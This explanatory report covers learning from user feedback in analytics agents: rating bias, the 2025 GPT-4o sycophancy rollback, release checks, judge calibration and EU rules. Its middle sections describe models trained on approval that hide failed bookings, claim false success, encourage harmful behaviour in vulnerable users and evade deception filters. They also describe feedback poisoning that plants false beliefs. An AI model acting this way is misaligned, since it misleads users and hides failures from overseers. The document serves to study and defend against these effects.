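A company can try to correct the approval rate for who responds, but the clicks alone don't contain enough information, because they provide only two numbers and the correction involves three unknowns (the share of satisfied users and the click rate of each group). The 44 approvals and 12 complaints in the worked example could come from 880 satisfied users who click 5% of the time and 120 dissatisfied users who click 10% of the time. They could just as well come from 440 satisfied users who click 10% of the time and 560 dissatisfied users who click about 2% of the time.

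Morandi and Viswanathan get around this by grouping questions by topic and making assumptions about how people click. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to, allowing both figures to vary. They tested the method with simulated clicks on 10,232 chatbot answers, 62% of which were good according to GPT-4. The raw ratings suggested that 26% were good, while the corrected estimate was 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. Similar methods without these assumptions were off from GPT-4's figure by 22 to 33 percentage points.

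The test favoured the correction, because the 7% it assumed was also the average base rate in the simulation. When the simulated users were no more likely to click after a bad answer than after a good one, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points for the raw ratings to 12.5. The plausible range is also too wide to show whether last week's change to an agent helped.

Even a perfect correction for who responds would estimate how many users were satisfied, not how many answers were right. In the worked example, the corrected figure would be 88%, which is further from the true accuracy of 70% than the uncorrected 79%. The extra complaints from dissatisfied users had partly offset the effect of errors that nobody noticed. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation couldn't show this problem because every simulated rating matched the quality of the answer.

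Giving experts' ratings more weight helps with unnoticed errors if the experts know the subject of the question. The relevant expertise may not be in SQL. In the study of editable explanations, participants with different levels of SQL expertise performed about equally well. A finance manager who can't read a query may still be the best judge of a revenue figure, but she has no special knowledge of delivery times.

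Suppose finance staff ask 200 of the 1,000 questions and notice 80% of the wrong answers they receive, while everyone else notices 30%. The total is still 120 noticed errors. About 8% of finance approvals would then be for wrong answers, compared with 23% of other approvals. But finance would supply only about 12 clicks, too few to measure anything precisely, so their ratings would be more useful for deciding which complaints to investigate first.

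Software can also abstain when a reaction is unclear, as version 3 of Kongsilp's reader did. Li and colleagues' system similarly discards vague or conflicting parts of a message. Abstaining reduces misreading but also misses some real approval: version 3 recognised 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2. It also requires a model that can recognise unclear reactions, and even the much larger model Kongsilp used to label the training data mistook about half of the sarcastic replies for approval. Abstaining doesn't help when a user clearly and sincerely gives thanks for a wrong number.

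The most direct remedy, as with training, is to check answers against figures that finance has confirmed. Many questions have no such figure, so the company also needs an expert to check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody rated. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would contain about 30 wrong answers, of which about 28 would have received no click. The accuracy estimate would centre on 70%, with a margin of about nine points either way, slightly narrower than the margin on the approval rate.

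Having experts check answers takes much more work than counting clicks. At 15 minutes an answer, 100 checks would take 25 hours. The experts also need to know what counts as right. Lee relabelled 50 of the test questions after a delay, without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals for all 35 questions in the other categories but for only 11 of the 15 ambiguous ones. An expert checking an answer about "revenue last quarter" therefore needs finance's written definition of a quarter as well as the query.

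## Can training on approval teach an agent to please or mislead its users?

It can. If users approve of a pleasing answer more often than an accurate one, training on their approval makes pleasing answers more common, even if no one intends it. OpenAI believes this effect contributed to a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025. In experiments with simulated users, training on approval taught models to conceal failures and single out vulnerable people. How often this happens in ordinary products is much less clear.

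### Two answers for a hopeful manager

Suppose a sales manager hopes his campaign worked and asks the agent whether sales rose last quarter. Sales from August to October were 38 million, down 5% from 40 million in the previous quarter. But October was strong, with 15 million after September's 12 million. The agent might give either of these answers:

- **Accurate:** "No. Sales fell 5% to 38 million, although October was strong."
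- **Pleasing:** "Yes, sales are growing fast. October was up 25% on September, at 15 million."

Both answers use correct figures, but the second gives the manager the wrong idea about the quarter. Suppose 80% of the managers who rate the pleasing answer approve of it, compared with 50% for the accurate one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. If the reward is the approval rate, the best possible result for these two answers is:

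```
new odds of the pleasing answer
    = old odds × exp( (0.8 − 0.5) / β )
```

With β at 0.1, the odds of the pleasing answer rise about twentyfold, so an agent that gave it 10% of the time would give it 69% of the time after one round. If the developer starts a second round from the new model, the share reaches 98%. A stronger penalty slows this down. With β at 0.3, the first round raises the share only to 23%. Real training is less tidy, but the calculation, which does not depend on whether sales actually rose, shows that a modest difference in approval can have a large effect.

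Some of what the agent learns may be useful. If a more tactful version of the accurate answer received 65% approval, training would favour it over the blunt version, but would still favour the misleading answer over both. The same incentive had a milder effect on Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye because farewells received hearts.

A team that tries two prompts and keeps the one with more thumbs-up also selects for pleasing answers, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights.

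### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had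 been keeping sycophancy in check.

The two answers about sales can show how harmless changes might combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward scores the accurate answer 0.2 higher, and the rest of the total comes from approval. (OpenAI hasn't given its weights, so these numbers are invented.)

| Change | Weight on approval | Pleasing answer's lead in approval | Accurate answer's weighted lead | Pleasing answer's weighted lead | Training favours |
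|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | Accurate |
| Approval reward added | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.09 | Accurate |
| Memory makes flattery more persuasive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | Accurate |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | Pleasing |

A developer who tested each change separately would see no problem. OpenAI did find that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

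OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

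The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, the same evidence the reward used. A model that had learned to earn approval would therefore do well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

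The case is good evidence that a reward based on ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the new reward was the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only that reward.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also said it would test for sycophancy before deployment, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish the known limitations of each one.

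OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback, but didn't explain the change. The company was also trying to measure long-term usefulness and paid attention to whether people came back. Return visits may be a better measure than a quick click, but they can still reward an agent for pleasing its users, since a manager who keeps hearing that sales are growing has a good reason to come back.

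OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

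OpenAI continued to use user signals with GPT-5. The software that chose which GPT-5 model should answer a question learned from users' preferences, when they switched models, and measured correctness. Sycophancy also remained a concern. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, reports that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when warranted.

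### An experiment with simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the incentive under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated this cycle:

1. The model talked to simulated users.
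2. A language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. KTO, the method that learns from single ratings, trained the model on those conversations.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment covered four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
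|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a trip, table or event | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To hide the failure |
| Advice on trying something risky | Encouraging the user to do it, because the simulated user then enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

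In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Mentioning the error led to low ratings, which the model avoided by claiming that the booking had succeeded, asking for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggesting that the trip might be a bad idea.

These harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had rarely shown most of them before. The same training also produced harmful behaviours in larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Some behaviours carried over between tasks. For example, a model trained only to give advice also began to lie about bookings.

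**Targeting.** In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and notes about each user's character hinted at which users these were. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This was the best way to raise its ratings because each group got the answer it preferred.

The clue could be unrelated to any weakness. In a follow-up test, half of the users were vulnerable, and the only relevant difference in the profiles was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than when the notes described people as gullible. An analytics agent could use a job title or a remembered preference in the same way if it happened to predict how someone rates answers.

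Averages can hide this problem. If an agent misleads 2% of its users and serves the rest well, a random sample of 50 users will contain one misled user on average, and about 36% of samples will contain none. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference.

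Feedback from paid annotators is harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual annotator, while a deployed agent often has access to a user's history, role and preferences.

### Why safety data and filters weren't enough

Williams and colleagues first mixed public examples of safe and unsafe answers into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the public sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

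The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and keep harmful ones from counting as good examples. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- a written set of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a cut-off at 2;
- the general instruction again, but with rejected conversations used as bad examples instead of being discarded.

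Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the last two didn't add up when they were combined. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

With the filter in place, the booking agent stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking. The judge could see the error and had explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still missed many of these subtler attempts. A filter can therefore make the remaining misconduct harder to detect.

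Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When a model trained with a user population that was 10% vulnerable wrote out its reasoning before giving harmful advice, it almost always argued that the advice was good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer.

### Do these results apply to real users and newer models?

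No real person rated anything in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A small language model predicted what people would like, and the researchers picked settings in which they expected trouble. The booking software always failed, and users who took a harmful risk had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this were unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it does, and that their results require only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. Releasing such models to the public and retraining them on people's reactions would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

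This reply is partly convincing, because the 2% result means the problem can arise even if most users aren't easy to exploit. But it still depends on vulnerable users consistently rewarding harmful answers and on the model being able to recognise those users. Real users rate few answers, and their ratings are noisy, so targeting might take far longer to develop or not develop at all. Williams and colleagues do cite some evidence from people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. However, those evaluators were annotators, not users, and the stakes were lower.

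Newer models have also had more training against deception. The closest published comparison to the booking experiment is in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it couldn't complete, for instance because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
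| Deceptive answers about an image that was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench, a test of declining unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

These are large improvements, though the models differ in other ways. The three tests with the largest gains resemble the situations OpenAI trained the model on. The smaller gain on AbstentionBench suggests that some of the model's honesty may be limited to situations like those in its training. OpenAI continued to measure deceptive behaviour in the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

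Researchers have also begun to study manipulation with real participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the US, the UK and India that measured changes in beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health. That work and OpenAI's tests show that the harm remains worth testing for, but they assess models after training and don't isolate the effect of training on approval. The 2024 experiment isolates that effect, but only with older models and simulated users.

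### How an analytics agent could hide a failure

Like the person booking a trip, an analytics agent's user usually sees the answer and not the steps behind it. Suppose she asks for last quarter's revenue, but October's orders haven't loaded. An honest agent would say that October is missing and that August and September came to 23 million, while another agent might answer only "23 million".

Say 60% of users approve of the honest answer. The other answer gets 90% approval from people who don't notice the gap and 10% from those who do. If a share d of users notice, its approval rate is:

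0.9(1 − d) + 0.1d = 0.9 − 0.8d

The misleading answer's approval rate is higher than 60% unless at least 37.5% of users notice the gap. If only 25% noticed, it would get 70% approval and training would favour it. Users pointed out a similar share of the factual errors in Cai and colleagues' chatbot logs. Many people would probably notice a whole missing month, but far fewer would notice two missing days.

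An analytics agent could use equivalents of the other tactics from the booking experiment too. After a query fails, it could ask the user which region she means, although she has already specified it. It could also suggest that quarterly revenue isn't a very useful measure and offer customer numbers instead. Neither reply contains a false figure, so a judge that checks only the numbers would accept both. Cursor's coding agent similarly learned to ask questions to avoid making edits that could earn a penalty.

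Unlike the therapy and advice settings, analytics has a trace that records whether a query failed and which data it returned, so software can check the answer against it without asking the user. A team that trains on approval should exclude from training any approved answer that leaves out a failure shown in the trace, and should reward answers that admit the failure even if the user disliked them. This check won't catch missing data if the query runs normally, so the team also needs to specify how recent and complete the data should be.

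### Deliberately false ratings

Users could also submit false ratings to change what the agent tells everyone else. For example, a sales team might do this to get the agent to report revenue without subtracting refunds.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) tested how much influence one ordinary user could have with only prompts and ratings. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of honest and malicious feedback. When 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious, a model chose a false claim about an invented animal on between 51% and 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

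The attack worked even when most of the feedback was honest. When it used false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without malicious examples. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share, perhaps because they all pushed the model in the same direction while the honest ones were about other subjects.

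The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The model reverted to its earlier knowledge of the invented animal and the news, even when 40% of up to 5,000 examples were malicious. When half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. In programming, however, it used an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions after training on the smaller mixture of 2,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, the definitions of metrics such as revenue may be vulnerable, since a model already knows how to calculate revenue both before and after refunds.

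The results don't show that the attack would work on a commercial product. The models were small, the researchers assembled the feedback themselves, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. With DPO, the method that trains on pairs, the effect also looks much smaller, at around 11% on multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues didn't test a defence.

Other researchers have tested defences, mostly in simpler settings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applied a method for certifying resistance to poisoned data to a simple reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studied attackers who swap the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset. For a simple type of model, developers can calculate before training how much each swap could matter, which depends on how different the two answers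 are.

The defence removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, where K is the maximum number of false labels the developer expects. Another version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Neither version has to identify the false labels, but both remove or reduce the influence of honest comparisons that may be among the most informative. Removal works best when attackers concentrate on high-impact comparisons. The mathematical guarantees cover only the simple models, and the method needs pairs of answers, which an analytics tool rarely collects.

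A different defence judges the people instead of the comparisons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate a trust value α for each rater while training the reward model:

```
chance that the rater prefers A to B
    = σ( α × (reward of A − reward of B) )
```

The function σ is also used in DPO and KTO. If A's reward is 2 points higher, a rater with α = 1 prefers A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers A 12% of the time. The method learns from the first rater, ignores the second and reverses the ratings of the third. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, it identified the correct direction about 99% of the time. It also outperformed several alternatives on four simulated control tasks, none of which involved a chatbot.

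The method needs a reliable majority because reversing every reward and every trust value would explain the ratings equally well. This is a serious weakness for analytics. If most employees approve of the answer 33 million and only the finance team consistently prefers 38 million, the method could classify finance as hostile and reverse its ratings. The method also needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate a trust value, and most users of an analytics tool supply hardly any.

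When an agent saves corrections to shared memory without a curator's approval, false feedback is a bigger risk through that memory than through training, because one false statement can have an effect that would take a hundred or more false ratings to produce in training.

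## What checks should stand between feedback and a live change?

A mistaken or malicious correction does much less harm if a team catches it before it affects other users. Checks made before release can also catch mistakes in the repair itself. Suppose the finance manager has reported the 33 million and the curator has drafted a rule about fiscal quarters. The curator could take the rule through these steps.

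| Step | What the curator does | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the complaint | Checks the calendar with finance | A mistaken complaint, such as one about the correct 38 million |
| 2. Add it to the regression set | Saves the question and its confirmed answer among the tests she reruns after every change | A later change that undoes the repair |
| 3. Test on other questions | Runs questions that nobody used to write the rule | A rule that fits only the original case or breaks other answers |
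| 4. Inspect the answers | Reads the queries behind the answers that changed | A right total from a wrong method |
| 5. Release to a few users | Turns the rule on for one team | Problems missing from the tests, such as unusual wording |
| 6. Watch | Tracks complaints, errors, refusals and clarifying questions | Rare failures and later changes in the data |
| 7. Keep a way back | Saves the previous version and practises restoring it | None, but it limits the harm from whatever the other steps missed |

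The curator should run the new test on the old agent first. If the old agent passes, the test doesn't reproduce the fault. The questions in step 3 stop being a fair test once she has studied the failures and rewritten the rule to fix them. She can then add them to the regression set, but she needs new questions for the next round.

Software companies often release a change to a random few per cent of users. That works badly for a shared definition, because two colleagues could ask the same question and get 38 million and 33 million. It is better to switch a whole team at once or let testers try a copy. Databricks' *Create and manage a Genie Agent* explains that curators can clone an agent and edit the clone without affecting the original. The testers should include ordinary users, because a curator with full access would never see failures caused by missing permissions. Genie applies each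 person's data permissions and returns an empty response when someone asks about data they can't access.

The team should decide in advance what would stop the release. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease because the numbers were good. That kind of decision is easier to make when nobody has agreed on a stopping rule.

Rolling back a change also takes preparation. Databricks employee anhhchu, who writes on the company's technical blog, warns that editing instructions only in Genie's interface leaves no version history or way to roll back. anhhchu suggests keeping the agent's configuration in a version-controlled file, with separate development and live copies. Databricks' *Use the Genie Agents API* shows that this configuration can hold both the instructions and the test questions. Restoring last week's file could therefore delete the new test along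 with the bad rule, so the curator should save the test as its own version before she adds the rule. After a rollback, she can use the traces to find who received a wrong figure and tell them.

### How Genie scores its test questions

A Genie agent can hold up to 500 test questions, which Databricks calls benchmarks. In the default mode, the curator supplies a query that gives the right answer. Genie answers the question in a new conversation, and the software compares the two results.

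| Genie's result | Rating |
|---|---|
| Identical SQL or an identical result | Good |
| The same data in a different order | Good |
| Numbers that match when rounded to four significant digits | Good |
| An error or an empty result | Bad |
| Extra columns | Bad |
| A single value that differs from the correct one | Bad |
| A result the software can't assess, or no query to compare it with | Needs manual review |

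Under these rules, an answer of 33 million fails if the expected answer is 38 million. But 33,004,000 passes against 33,000,000, a difference that may be fine for a presentation but unacceptable in an audit. A correct answer with a helpful extra column fails. The software also compares only the first 5,000 rows, so it can reject a long result that is correct but in a different order.

A matching result doesn't prove that the rule is sound. A query with August to October hard-coded would be rated Good until the next quarter ended. The curator can catch the mistake earlier by also asking for revenue in "the last complete quarter before 10 March 2026".

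The stored answers can be wrong too. Genie can write the answer query itself, and a curator can replace a stored answer with Genie's latest response. Databricks tells curators to review generated queries. If a curator accepted a query that used July to September, every later test would count the original mistake as correct.

Databricks recommends two to four phrasings of each question, so 500 entries might cover only 125 to 250 different questions. The same menu lets a curator save an exchange as a test or as an example for Genie to learn from. If she saves it as both, the test mainly measures whether Genie can find a stored answer.

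An LLM judge grades longer, multi-step answers and can use a note from the curator. The note should include the fiscal calendar, since a judge without it may rate the unrepaired answer higher.

### Testing the method as well as the number

At Thumbtack, the agent often gave a plausible figure from the wrong table, so comparing results would miss many of its faults. Kolli and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, therefore grades the agent's trace. For each question, an expert writes a "golden answer", which a second analyst reviews. It can list the required tables, dates, filters and steps of analysis, an acceptable range for the number, and claims the agent must not make.

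The agent then answers each question three times, in separate sessions and in random order. Before grading, the team checks that the runs are valid, since a failed database login could look like a bad answer. Each check then returns yes (1 point), partial (0.5), no (0) or unknown. Unknowns don't count towards the pass rate, but they lower a separate coverage rate. If 20 runs produced six yeses, two partials, two noes and ten unknowns, the pass rate would be 70% and the coverage 50%. The pass rate alone wouldn't show that half of the runs had no verdict.

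Kolli and colleagues tested two configurations on 50 questions, producing 300 traces. The faster one gave up early on 73% of runs. The slower, more capable one never did, but it changed the tables it used or its interpretation between runs on 41 of the 50 questions, and was fully stable on only one. A single passing run is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked.

The comparison between the configurations is less informative because the faster one failed the validity check, which makes its quality scores untrustworthy under the method's rules.

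The main drawback is that each golden answer took a data scientist a few hours to write. Only the ten finance questions had complete ones, and writing 50 at three hours each would take 150 hours. It makes sense to write them for figures that reach the board and compare results for the rest.

### Why ratings can't show a small improvement

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2.0% of answers and a repair reduces this to 1.8%. A team could give the old version to one group and the new version to another, then compare the rates. The number of answers needed in each group is:

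```
n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

  = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ 0.0196 + 0.0177 ] / 0.002²

  ≈ 73,000
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

An agent that answers 5,000 questions a month would need 29 months to fill both groups. At AgentOnto's pace of 144 sessions a week, with five answers per session, it would take almost four years. The test would probably need even more answers, because ratings from the same person or conversation tend to be alike. A month of 5,000 answers would be enough to detect only a much larger change, such as complaints halving from 2.0% to 1.0%, which takes about 2,300 answers per group. Even then, complaints might have fallen because users had become worse at noticing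 errors.

**Paired tests** need far fewer answers than tests that give each version different questions, because neither version can get an easier set. Suppose the old version answers 150 of 200 test questions correctly. The new one fixes 15 of its errors but breaks four answers that were right, for a total of 161. Only those 19 questions help distinguish the versions. If the repair had made no real difference, each would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would happen about 2% of the time. If each version had answered its own set of 200 questions, a gap at least as large as 150 to 161 would happen by chance about 19% of the time.

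This calculation treats the questions as independent, so four phrasings of one question should count once. With an agent as unstable as Thumbtack's, the team should also run each question several times. The four broken answers still matter despite the net gain of 11. If one of them is the payroll tax figure, the curator should fix the rule before releasing it.

**Expert review** also takes less time in a paired test, because the expert can concentrate on the answers that changed. At 15 minutes a pair, 19 pairs take less than five hours. The expert shouldn't know which version each answer came from. This review doesn't catch errors that both versions share, so the team still needs occasional checks of randomly chosen answers.

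### Do calibrated judges predict live results?

LLM judges can grade many more answers than experts can, but a team should first compare their verdicts with human ones. The best production evidence comes from customer support. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tested an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. Three analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples for each judge and explained their decisions, and the majority label counted as correct. GEPA, the prompt-search method, then used those explanations to rewrite the judges' instructions. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the analysts on examples not used in the rewriting.

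| What the judge checked | Always choosing the commoner label | Handwritten instructions | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Concise replies | 51% | 74% | 77% |

With handwritten instructions, the second judge did worse than a rule that always gave the same verdict, and the bank could tell only because it had human labels. The improvement to 89% is uncertain because the test used only 27 examples (30% of 90). The judge of delivery data, probably the closest to analytics, was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

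GEPA also made models agree with one another more often when they acted as judges. On card reissues, agreement between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But models can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all lack the same fact about the company.

Nubank used the judges to rule out unpromising versions and tried each of the others on 1% of traffic before releasing it more widely. Across 11 versions, including the baseline, those with fewer failures in offline tests tended to satisfy customers more. The two best cut the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and gained 37 points on a score based on customers' willingness to recommend the service. Another version improved only slightly in both offline tests and live use.

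This is good evidence that offline scores can separate large improvements from negligible ones, but weaker evidence that they can detect a small repair. Later versions also gained abilities, such as reissuing a card without human help, that would raise both scores. The relationship between offline and live gains also differed between products. Nubank's debt-management agent raised customer satisfaction by 40 points, although its judges recorded only 3.5 points fewer failures. The live measure was satisfaction, which in analytics can be high even when the agent gives a wrong number.

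After its live release, another Nubank agent resolved slightly fewer cases without human help because some requests to the language model temporarily failed.

Dropbox's account is encouraging but less detailed. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a chat agent that answers questions from company documents and messages. Human evaluators graded internal chats and recorded what had gone wrong, and the team adjusted its judges to match. The team then replayed past chats with each candidate prompt and compared the results with the current prompt's on the same examples. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%.

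Offline gains were followed by live gains, but Jumani and Meyerzon don't report how often the judges agreed with people. The live results concern the same kinds of failure that the judges look for, so a judge's blind spot could affect both sets of results. An analytics team that copies this method also needs a snapshot of the old data, or new orders will change the totals.

### Stricter checks for wider changes

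Checks should be stricter for changes that affect more people and are harder to undo. For example, a new definition of revenue needs more scrutiny than a request for bar charts.

| Change | Checks before release | First users | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | Software reruns the last question and confirms that no figure changed | The person who asked | She deletes the note |
| Shared instruction | Curator's approval, regression set and unseen questions | One team | Restore the previous version |
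| Metric definition | The same tests, approval from the responsible department, and a review of traces and affected reports | Testers using a copy, then everyone at an announced time | Restore the old definition and notify people who received affected figures |
| Model weights | All of these tests, plus tests for flattery, hidden failures and lost skills | A small share of users, then more | Restore the previous model |

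If the software finds that a "personal preference" changes a figure, it should send the request to a curator.

A company should run the full set of tests when it replaces the underlying model, even if it didn't train the new one. When Nubank moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model, unlike the old one, didn't look up customer data before replying unless the prompt told it to. Adding one instruction solved the problem. A company that buys its agent may not control when the vendor changes the model, so it should also rerun its regression set on a schedule.

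### Who may read, keep and train on conversations?

Curators can't investigate complaints without reading some of what users asked. In Genie, an agent's managers can read users' conversations by default, except those that began before Databricks introduced conversation sharing, which remain private. If a conversation is private, managers can still see the user's questions, but not the full exchange or its results. Even a question can be sensitive, such as "How much sick leave has my deputy taken?" A full conversation may also contain data that the curator's own permissions would block. Before users start typing, the company should tell them who can read their conversations.

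Nubank masks or removes identifying and financial details before using conversations in tests. It limits and audits access, and its contracts forbid outside model suppliers from training on its data. An analytics team could adopt all these measures, but if it masked every figure, it couldn't investigate a complaint about revenue.

Deletion has to cover copies as well. Genie's managers can permanently delete a conversation for all users, but a test question copied from it may survive, so the curator should remove personal details when copying it. Short retention also makes complaints harder to investigate. According to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, an older user guide, query results are kept for seven days. A curator who opens a complaint after two weeks would have to rerun the query, perhaps on changed data.

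Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis to train a model on personal data. Consent can provide one, but it is often a poor choice at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. Permission to use a conversation to answer a question doesn't automatically cover training on it.

In some circumstances, people can also ask a company to erase their data, but deleting a conversation from the log doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The company should record which conversations it used to train each version, so that it can leave out the deleted ones when it retrains from an earlier model. It may also have to retire the existing model, depending on factors such as whether anyone could recover the person's data from it. A written rule about fiscal quarters avoids most of this difficulty because it needn't contain personal data.

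### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives. For example, an agent might recommend employees for promotion and then learn from records of who was promoted. If its early recommendations were biased, the records would seem to confirm them.

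This rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone it, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies weren't ready. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Those uses include employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.

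An agent that only reports company revenue would normally fall outside these categories, but one intended to evaluate employees' performance or decide whether a person should get a loan would probably be covered. A developer can claim an exemption for a system on the list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before release. The exemption isn't available if the system profiles people.

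The Act leaves some doubt about what counts as continuing to learn. Nightly retraining clearly counts, and a shared memory that saves users' corrections probably does. A curator's occasional edit is harder to classify.

A company can also become subject to the rules by changing what a tool is used for. For example, a company that buys a general analytics agent and sets it up to rank sales staff for dismissal may take on the legal duties of the system's provider. The company should get legal advice before making that change, even if the agent already has access to the sales data.
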